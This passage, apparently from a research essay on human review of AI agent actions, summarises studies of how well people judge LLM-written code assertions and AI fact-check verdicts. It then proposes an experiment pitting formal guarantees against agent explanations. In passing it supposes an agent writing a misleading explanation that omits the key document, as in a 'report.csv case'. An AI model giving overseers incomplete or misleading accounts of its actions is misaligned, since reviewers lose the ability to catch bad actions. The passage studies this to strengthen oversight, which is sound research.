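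In the closest study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of short programs. Each program came with an assertion, a line of code stating a property that a computer can test on the program's result. A language model had written the assertions, and the assertion was incorrect in half the cases. Most cases also had a comment describing the assertion in English, and some of these comments were deliberately inaccurate or incomplete.

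The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, for a d′ of only about 0.6. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better overall. One program returned the items common to two lists, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion required the result to keep duplicates from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] when the right result was [1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong.

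With fully accurate English comments, programmers spent longer on the task but were not significantly more accurate than with no comment. They did worst when the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, judging 54% of those assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference could be chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with accurate comments. Incomplete comments also raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. An English sentence beside a checked property on an approval screen could cause the same problem if it described only part of the property.

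But the programmers were judging whether a property was right. A reviewer of agent actions usually sees a property someone else chose, marked "holds" or "does not hold", and must decide what that result implies. The study is therefore better evidence about writing and checking specifications than about approving actions.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on whether a claim was true and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could open two documents containing evidence. Two of the three groups also got a prose explanation, either of the verdict or of how certain the AI was. Participants used correct verdicts 73% of the time and incorrect ones 36% of the time. The explanations made no significant difference to either figure, and d′, a measure of how well participants distinguished correct verdicts from incorrect ones, was about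 1.0 in all three groups.

The explanations led fewer people to open all the documents: 55% to 57% of those with an explanation did so, compared with 83% of those without one. People with an explanation seem to have used it in place of some of the evidence. That did no measurable harm here, where the explanations drew on the same documents. It could do more harm if an agent wrote the explanation and left out the document that mattered, as in the report.csv case.

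Two earlier experiments involved formal verification, the one with the investment adviser and the one by Guo and colleagues on students' proofs. Neither gave people an agent's persuasive explanation as the alternative.

A direct test would give reviewers the same requests with a formal guarantee, the agent's explanation, both or neither. The result would depend heavily on which bad actions the researchers included. Reviewers with the guarantee would almost certainly do better if every bad action broke a checked property. But if the property was too loose and every bad action satisfied it, the guarantee wouldn't help reviewers and might mislead them, while an honest explanation could reveal the problem. Researchers would therefore need to include both kinds of bad action and report the results for each separately. They would also need to test both honest and misleading explanations.
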